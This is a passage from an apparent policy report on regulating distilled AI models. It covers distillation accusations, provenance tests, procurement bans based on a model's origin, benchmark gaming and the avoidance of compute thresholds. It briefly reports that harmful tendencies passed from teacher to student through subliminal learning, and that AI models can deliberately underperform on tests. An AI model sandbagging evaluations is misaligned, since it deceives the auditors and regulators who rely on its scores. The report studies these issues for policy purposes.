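Some traits pass from teacher to student in ways that a developer wouldn't notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with suspicious associations. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started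 from different base models, so it mostly concerns companies that distil their own models.

None of these studies compared how much a student model and its teacher help people with the same dangerous task. That comparison would be more useful to a regulator than more mathematics scores.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that leading companies use on their own models, but objected that the three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) placed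 the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

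The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The number of tokens can't settle whether that is true. Even 10 billion tokens would be tiny beside the trillions used in pre-training, but the models distilled from R1 show that a small set of good examples can matter a great deal. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model would have been trained on AI-written text from the web. The American companies and agencies have records that could be used to check such denials, but the public can't examine most of them.

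That same month, American AI companies warned the authorities about increasingly sophisticated distillation campaigns, and China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Martindale thinks companies may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but that developers who buy other people's recorded conversations with a model are much harder to stop. In November, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models, and found that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

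If the accusations are true, several widely used open-weight models were partly distilled from models that American laws may cover, but this does not affect how those laws classify the distilled models.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main response in Congress treats distillation as theft. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill would have the government assess foreign attempts to extract the abilities of closed-source American models and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it.

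The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. A day later, the White House science office released a memorandum on the same problem, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, and there is no sign that it has become law since.

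Supporters see the bill partly as a complement to export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies get around limits on AI chips by distilling American models instead of training their own. Hansen thinks slowing Chinese companies down would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

The bill would use a model's lineage to identify companies to punish, and wouldn't require anyone to test or safeguard the student model. It wouldn't cover a Chinese company that distilled an American open-weight model, or an American company that distilled Claude without permission. New York's clause applied whether or not the teacher's owner had agreed to the distillation. That makes more sense for a safety law, because permission doesn't make the student less dangerous.

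### Automatic inheritance or a test for each student

Automatic inheritance would give every student its teacher's category. A developer that knows what it trained on could apply the rule easily, even before the student is finished. But the rule would treat R1's smallest student, which could run on a phone, the same as the 32-billion-parameter one. It would also give developers a reason to hide where their training data came from.

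Testing each student would put only the capable ones in the category, but evaluators can only test the students they know about. Suppose developers distil 1,000 models from Heron in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. Inheritance would cover all 20, along with the 980 harmless ones. If evaluators gave every model a quick test that recognises 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, they would find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 others. If they knew about only 300 of the models, a roughly random sample, they would find about five of the 20.

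Regulators would probably do better than that, since the strongest student models tend to attract attention. But regulators may still hear of a model only after its developer has published the weights, when testing can no longer prevent its spread.

New York's clause combined the two approaches. It covered a student only if its teacher was a frontier model and the student was about as capable, so somebody would have had to compare the two models. The bill didn't specify which tests to use or how close the scores had to be. A student that reached 90% of its teacher's score might count as similar, but one that reached 60% in mathematics and 30% in biology would be hard to classify.

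A rebuttable presumption would handle this better. A student of a covered model would start in the category, and its developer could remove it by showing that it was much weaker than the teacher at the abilities the law regulates. The developer knows the lineage and has the model, so testing would be cheaper for the developer than searching for unknown students would be for a regulator. A minimum size or cost would exempt hobbyists, but to cover students like Wren, the minimum cost for the distillation step would have to be far below $5 million.

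Under a presumption of this kind, a distilled model should inherit its teacher's presumed danger but not its clearance. Even if a regulator has accepted Heron because of its filters and refusals, Wren may have neither, so its developer would need to assess Wren's safeguards from the beginning. The rule would work best for companies that a regulator can reach and that keep honest records. If a foreign developer denied using the teacher, the regulator would first have to prove that it had.

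## Can a model's parentage be proved?

If both sets of weights are available, a statistical test can usually show whether one model was made from the other. The evidence is weaker when an investigator can see only a model's answers. Proving that a model has no forbidden ancestor is very hard. Several American rules on government purchasing now depend on such questions because they exclude models based on who developed them, regardless of their compute or abilities.

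### Rules based on origin

The strictest rule is Section 1532 of the defence policy law for the 2026 fiscal year, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces. It bans "covered artificial intelligence" from the Department of Defense's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The term means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also includes AI developed by DeepSeek's parent company, High Flyer, by any company High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and by any company in which High Flyer has a stake of at least 20%. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research or security testing. The same law bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek's model, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

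For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the Secretary to consider excluding models that pose a national security risk. Contractors must stop using those models only if the Secretary issues guidance requiring it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section as a general ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which goes further than the statute.

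The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, first proposed a much broader rule. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have banned foreign AI from GSA contracts, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*). Under a June draft, contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of models developed and run by American companies, but could still use incidental foreign components such as open-source software, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

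The final clause took effect on 19 October. It keeps some requirements on origin and foreign control, but prime contractors don't have to pass these on to subcontractors for "fully open" models. Developers of these models publish their code and data as well as their weights. Models with only their weights published get no such exception (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations should follow the government's data, "not the model's authorship".

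In November, the chairs of two House committees went further and proposed that Congress bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Less than two weeks later, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

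### Is Cursor's model Chinese?

Composer 2 is the main in-house model in Cursor, a programming tool made by the American company Anysphere. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A report reposted on Slashdot identifies the base as Kimi.

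The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls any model modified from a base model a "derivative", so Composer 2 is a derivative of a Chinese model. But the defence law uses "developed by". Its automatic ban does not cover Composer 2, assuming Moonshot has no link to High Flyer. If the Secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's models, a contractor using Composer 2 could argue that Anysphere had developed it. The department could answer that the contractor was still running weights Moonshot had trained.

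The phrase "successor artificial intelligence" appears only in the part about DeepSeek and High Flyer, where the successor must itself be "developed by" one of the listed companies. That wording describes DeepSeek's next model better than an American company's fine-tuned copy of the current one, but the copy may still be covered because it contains DeepSeek's weights. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* warns that the phrase raises complex questions, and that contractors should expect to certify compliance and risk liability for false claims.

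The wording also covers some models built from American weights. DeepSeek developed a new model when it trained Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the ban covers that model even though a comparison of weights would match it to Llama.

The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report shows more concern about derivatives. In the foreword, the two chairs complain that a downloaded model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without companies disclosing its origin. A ban that left out Composer 2 would do little about this, so the chairs probably want derivatives covered. But their term for the models, "PRC-developed", is no clearer than the defence law's wording.

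| Rule | Test of origin | Does it cover Composer 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence law, automatic ban | Developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer or a linked company | No |
| Defence law, optional guidance | Developed by a company from a listed country or under its control, among others | Only if the Secretary acts, and then arguably |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Any component developed by a non-US entity | Yes |
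| GSA final clause | Requirements on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components | The exceptions probably don't help it |
| House chairs' proposal | "PRC-developed" | Probably intended |

The answer is clearly yes only under the abandoned draft. That draft would have been the hardest to apply, because a contractor would have had to trace every component of every AI product it used.

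### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random values. Two models that start from different random values end up with different weights, even if their developers use the same design and data. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test, with a known error rate, of whether two models were trained independently. The test relies on the units within a layer having no natural order. If a developer swaps two units along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. The order of the units comes from the random starting weights, so the units of two independently trained models should line up no better than chance.

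To test whether another model came from Heron, an evaluator could measure how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffle Heron's units 999 times and measure again after each shuffle. If the unshuffled pair is more similar than all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that two independently trained models would produce such a result at most once in 1,000 tests.

The researchers applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one model in a pair had been heavily fine-tuned. But the exact p-values depend on assumptions about the models' design and training, and they no longer hold if someone changes the design or disguises the copy. For those cases, the researchers built a second test, which reliably distinguished related from unrelated models in their experiments but lacks the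 mathematical guarantee. It can also find which parts of two models are related, which is useful when a developer has reused only some of another model's layers.

Later work extended weight comparison to heavily retrained models. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2025) tested 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and classified all of them correctly. The tests included pruned models, from which a developer has removed some of the weights, and related models trained further on as many as 5.5 trillion tokens. That is more than the roughly 5 trillion that would make a modifier of Heron its provider under the European one-third rule, so a modified model can have a new legal provider and still be recognisable as a copy.

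A merged model's base can still be recognised, because developers usually average models that share a base, and the average stays close to it. *REEF* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this by comparing models' internal activity on the same inputs. It is harder to work out which fine-tuned versions of the base were merged.

Weight comparison usually cannot detect distillation at all. Wren started from its own random weights, so a test should find it independent of Heron. That result would be correct, but it would not help a regulator enforce a rule on distilled models.

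### Comparing outputs

Commercial developers rarely publish their weights, so outsiders usually have to compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one method. The tester gives the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The tester then checks how often the child agrees with unrelated control models, because any two competent models will agree fairly often.

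Suppose a suspect model agrees with Heron on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 540. The difference is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in 7,000 tests. (The calculation treats the two counts as independent, though a real test would take into account that they use the same prompts.)

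Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models it identified as derived really were, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The largest model they tested had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Heron's 400 billion, so the error rates for leading models could be quite different.

The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. If Heron and the suspect both specialise in medicine and none of the controls do, the two may agree unusually often because of their training data. A distilled student may also resemble its teacher. An output test might therefore connect Wren to Heron, but it couldn't show whether Wren's developer had copied Heron's weights, bought its answers or collected its text from the web. For Composer 2, which of these happened could decide whether a ban applied.

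Neither kind of comparison shows by itself which model came first. Release dates often do, although a company may have trained a model long before releasing it. Two similar models might also both descend from a third.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can get stronger evidence from a suspect model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) relies on the fact that models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should not show this pattern, so a model that does show it probably descends from the developer's own. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and in all but six cases the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or smaller. To use this method, a regulator would have to get the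 training order from the parent model's developer.

### What a 1% error rate does to a large search

A test that seems accurate for one pair of models can produce mostly false accusations when a regulator searches a large collection. For example, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models will flag about 100 if the regulator checks 10,000 models unrelated to a banned model.

If the collection also contains 50 real derivatives and the test finds 90% of them, it correctly flags 45. Only 45 of the 145 flagged models, or 31%, are then derived from the banned one. In a collection with 5,000 derivatives and 5,000 unrelated models, about 99% of the models flagged by the same test would be real derivatives. A precision of 90% or 95% on a research benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to a search where derivatives are rare.

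False matches increase when the regulator tests each model against several banned ones. Checking 10,000 unrelated models against 100 banned models takes a million comparisons, and a 1% error rate produces about 10,000 false matches. Requiring a p-value below one in a million would reduce that to about one. Weight tests with exact p-values can support such a strict cutoff if their assumptions hold.

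A perfect score on a small set of models can't support the same cutoff. Zeng and colleagues had no false positives among 90 unrelated pairs, but a test that wrongly flags 3% of unrelated pairs would produce the same result about 6% of the time. With a 3% error rate, the regulator would wrongly flag about 300 of its 10,000 models. The true rate may be well below 3%, but 90 pairs are too few to rule it out.

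### The Pangu dispute

The best-known public dispute about parentage shows how much such claims depend on the comparison with unrelated models. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei had just released with open weights. The group concluded that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights in each layer of both models were spread around their average. The two models' profiles, from first layer to last, had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group called this "extraordinary". People also noticed Alibaba copyright notices in some of the code Huawei published with the model.

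Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It described Pangu Pro MoE as the first model of its kind trained entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. That code could explain the copyright notices, since a developer can reuse the program that runs a model without using the model's weights.

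The correlation was weaker evidence than it looked. A profile reduces billions of weights to one number per layer for each type of attention weight. If the spread tends to rise with depth in most models, two unrelated models will have similar profiles. Critics reported that the same calculation gave high correlations for other pairs of models that nobody suspected were related. A reader can't turn 0.927 into a probability that Huawei copied Qwen without knowing how often unrelated models score that high.

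Days later, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu alleged that a team at Huawei had reused Qwen for other Pangu models and disguised the reuse. Nobody outside Huawei seems to have confirmed the writer's identity or account. HonestAGI was also anonymous, and no court or neutral laboratory appears to have ruled on either accusation.

Both models' weights were public, so a better test was possible in principle, but the models have different architectures. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while Qwen-2.5 14B is dense. A developer can convert a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of it several times and training further. A test would have to allow for that conversion, so it could not use the simplest exact p-values. Zeng and colleagues included such conversions among their pairs of related models, so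 later methods are better suited to this kind of dispute than HonestAGI's was.

### Proof by records

Huawei could have answered the accusation more convincingly with records from the start of training. A model with random weights predicts text no better than guessing, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its average error on the usual logarithmic scale is about ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. A model that starts from copied weights begins at perhaps 2 or 3. An early training log, along with the weights saved at the same time, would show how the model started.

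A company could invent a log, so an inspector needs a way to check it. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and records which data it used between them. The inspector then repeats a few stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Repeating 1% of Heron's 65-day training run would take about 16 hours on the same 16,000 chips. Results vary slightly between runs, so the inspector has to allow some difference. Other researchers have since found ways to forge records that fall within that allowance.

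Declaring a model's parentage takes much less work than proving it. Under the final GSA clause, contractors show compliance partly through statements from their subcontractors and records of their own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The House chairs want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models are inside a product. An analyst named Gogia, quoted on longform.social, wants it to list the base model's origin, the history of later modifications, the datasets and the hosting location. The list would need constant updating, because a supplier can replace a model without signing a new contract.

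Purchase records can't prove a model's parentage, because open weights are free to download. Airbnb, which uses Qwen models, and DoorDash, which has deployed 25 Chinese model families, both told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository.

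A declaration also makes the statistical tests more useful. If Anysphere declares Kimi as Composer 2's base, an inspector with both sets of weights needs only one comparison to confirm it. If a supplier declares that it trained its model from scratch, the inspector can compare the model with the 20 or so most likely parents. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, an honest supplier would have about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^20). A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would reduce that to 0.2%. Finding no match would rule out only those 20 parents. The inspector would still need the training records to exclude a parent that nobody had thought to check or whose weights were secret.

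## How do developers game thresholds and tests?

There is good evidence that AI developers have inflated their models' scores on public tests. But a company that wants to stay out of a regulated category needs a low score or a small compute total, and there seems to be no documented case of a developer deliberately arranging either. Firms in other industries have changed their size or products to avoid legal thresholds, and their behaviour suggests which AI thresholds are most vulnerable to gaming.

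### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its organiser, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

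Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of Heron, and each score has a standard error of 11 points. The highest of the 27 scores, which the company could publish, would on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true value.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere to the leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

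The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran simulations, but report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. That is plausible for luck alone, since it implies a standard error of about 5 points. Based on the scores, a model with an undeserved 11-point lead would be expected to win about 51.6% of contests against an equally able model, so luck can change a model's rank even though the lead implies little difference in ability.

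LMArena also says that any company may test several versions, and that helping developers find their best one is useful. This is a fair defence if the versions really differ and the company releases the one it tested.

Companies with many models on the leaderboard also receive more of its users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also fine-tuned a model with and without leaderboard data. When this data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows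 that a developer can greatly raise a model's score on a test without making the model much better in general.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. The submitted version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who downloaded the public model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the submitted version. When LMArena tested the public version, several older models beat it.

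Meta had labelled the submitted model "experimental", and the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could compare the answers. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that it was changing its own policies to prevent similar confusion (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It later promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

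Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, has since confirmed part of the story. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A regulator could make that harder by requiring a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with every score, so anyone with the released weights could check for a match.

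### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score too high because its training data included the questions or even the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, contains 500 real software problems from public code collections. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested for this leakage by using one of its models to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmers' solution or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

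Developers train on public code that included these solutions, so this does not show that anyone cheated. But seeing the solutions made models more likely to succeed, and OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had already seen.

The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features missing from the instructions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior exposure could hardly score above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of leakage.

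In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation because its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass.

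A law that used either benchmark as a cutoff could have misclassified models even if no developer had cheated. Leaked answers could have put a fairly harmless model in the regulated category, and overly strict tests could have kept a capable one out.

### A regulatory cutoff rewards low scores

In all the documented cases of gaming, developers had a commercial reason to want a high score, whereas a regulatory cutoff gives them a reason to want a low one, at least on tests of dangerous abilities. The leaderboard evidence therefore shows that developers sometimes manipulate scores, but not that any developer has lowered one to avoid regulation.

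The incentive to sell a model can partly offset the incentive to score low on tests that trigger regulation. Customers pay for models that are good at programming, and programming skill also helps with cyberattacks. A company that deliberately did badly on a programming test its customers follow would make its product look worse. This protection is weaker in biology, because few customers choose a model by how well it answers questions about pathogens.

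Companies don't always prefer the category with lighter requirements. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating despite the stricter safeguards that followed. A company may do this out of caution, but customers can also take a high danger rating as a sign that a model is powerful.

Researchers have shown that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests. In response, evaluators have asked for more access than the ability to question a finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process and records of how the company allocated its compute. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking those the company selected, and would protect their criteria against gaming. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

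*Frontier AI Auditing* also sets out four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So for now, a regulator that receives a low score from a company must partly trust that the company is being honest.

### Staying below a compute threshold

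*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes four ways to reach high capability while keeping training compute below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing an existing model (for example by distillation), expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computation to produce answers. It estimates that reuse can cut the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and that expansion can cut it by 20% to 76%.

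By the same estimates, a developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation for each answer. That would be ruinously expensive for a business serving millions of customers, but it might suit someone who needs only a few very good answers, which could include an attacker.

Developers commonly use all these methods to save money or improve their models. There seems to be no documented case of a developer using one, or stopping a training run early, to stay below a legal threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B was not far below the EU threshold, but one such model is not enough to establish its developer's motives.

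The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that avoidance is rare. Economists usually detect avoidance by looking for an unusual number of firms or products just on the less regulated side of a threshold. That method works when there are thousands of firms whose size is on record, but there are only a few dozen large AI models. Outside estimates of their compute can also be wrong by a factor of two or three, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations may look the same as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Developers below the EU threshold don't have to report their compute to the European Commission. The incentive is also recent, since enforcement of the EU duties began in August.

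### French firms and Japanese cars

In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information about its staff to the government. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50. American firms showed no such pattern.

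A firm that would otherwise have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, but one that could profitably employ 500 would lose far too much. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely. Most of the 3.4% came from unemployment, because firms above the threshold hired fewer people and wages did not fall enough for other firms to employ them. Firms that stayed small to avoid the duties account for only part of the loss.

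Japanese fuel-economy rules set a target for each weight class, and heavier classes had easier targets. A carmaker could therefore get an easier target by adding just enough weight to move a car into the next class. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that carmakers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier because of the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. That was about a tenth of a vehicle's weight, according to the energy research group E2e.

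The extra weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee put the loss from the expected additional deaths at roughly $1 billion a year.

### Which AI thresholds are most exposed?

At both the French and the Japanese thresholds, duties changed suddenly at a known number. Companies could control the measured quantity closely, and those near the threshold could cross it cheaply. Regulators cared about something other than the measured quantity, so a company could change the number without serving the rule's purpose. AI thresholds share these features to different degrees.

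| Threshold | How well can a company control the measure? | What does it lose by staying on the lighter side? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 employees (France) | Exactly | Little if it is near 50, a lot if it could grow much larger |
| Weight class (Japan) | Closely, when it designs the car | The cost of added weight |
| 10^25 or 10^26 training operations | Closely, before training starts | Little if the model would be just above, a lot if far above |
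| $500 million in revenue | Roughly | Sales and growth |
| Benchmark cutoff | Imperfectly, because scores vary by chance | Customers, if they follow the same test |
| Capability threshold in a company's own policy | The company makes the judgement itself | Trust, if outsiders find that it judged wrongly |

Compute thresholds look most like the French one. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and cuts the run to just below 10^25. At the rate of improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the developer would give up about one month of progress, which might be worth it to avoid the EU's safety duties. Heron's developer would have to give up about 15 months of progress to get below the threshold, and no company trying to compete with the leaders would do that.

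Developers of middling models are therefore the most tempted to shorten a training run to stay under the EU threshold. The companies with the largest training runs are too far above it to benefit much from doing so. Unlike making a car heavier, shortening a training run partly serves the rule's purpose, because less compute with the same methods produces a less capable model. The threshold fails when the developer makes up the lost capability in a way the law doesn't count.

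Revenue is harder to keep below a threshold without hurting the business, though a company could try to split into smaller ones. California's law addresses this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

Capability thresholds in company policies are the least like the French and Japanese thresholds because they have no exact number to stay below. But the company chooses many of the tests and interprets the results, so the main safeguard is outside scrutiny of those choices and interpretations.

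### Secret and rotating tests

Regulators can keep test questions secret, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmark, or replace them regularly. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, although they cost more than tasks collected from public code.

Keeping a benchmark secret doesn't protect it indefinitely. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted-access benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for example through combined datasets or another model's outputs. Frequent replacement also introduces errors, as the faults in SWE-Bench Pro showed. A regulator that changes its test every few months needs time and staff to check each new one.

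Secret tests mainly protect against inflated scores, but at a regulatory cutoff, scores that are too low are the bigger worry. Controlling which results count is part of the remedy. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score, including those for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A regulator could require developers to register each official test before running it and to submit all the results. It could also retest the final model on new tasks, which would remove the effect of earlier lucky or unlucky scores.

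### Using several measures

Developers may find it much harder to game several measures at once than to game one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls training compute difficult to manipulate but says partly redundant backup measures are still valuable. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the EU should supplement its compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

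Using several thresholds makes gaming harder only if crossing any one of them triggers the law's duties. If a developer must cross all of them, as with California's stricter duties, it can escape by staying below whichever one is easiest to avoid.

Using several measures also lets a regulator look for inconsistent results. If a model used as much compute as Heron and matched it in programming but did far worse on a cyber test, the regulator could ask why. There might be an innocent reason, such as a training set with little security material. Small discrepancies would mean little, since compute and benchmark scores correlate only loosely.

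### Graduated duties

If duties increase gradually, a company gains less by stopping just below a threshold. Suppose the EU's safety duties cost a developer $5 million once its model passes 10^25 operations. Cutting a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to just below the threshold would save the whole $5 million. If the cost instead rose evenly from zero at 5 × 10^24 to $5 million at 2 × 10^25, the same cut would save about $330,000.

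American fuel-economy rules use a slope, with targets that change smoothly with the area between a car's wheels. Carmakers have no particular size to aim for, but Ito and Sallee point out that they still have some reason to make every car larger. A slope spreads the incentive over all companies instead of concentrating it on those near a threshold. Japan's rules had many steps and carmakers clustered at them, so adding more steps would not have the same effect as a slope unless each step was small.

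Some AI duties would be hard to make gradual. A regulator can require more testing as compute increases, but a company either reports a serious incident or doesn't, and partly protecting a model's weights against theft may be little better than not protecting them. The most expensive duties, such as outside evaluations, are probably the best ones to make gradual, since they matter most to a company deciding whether to stay below a threshold.

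### Anti-avoidance clauses

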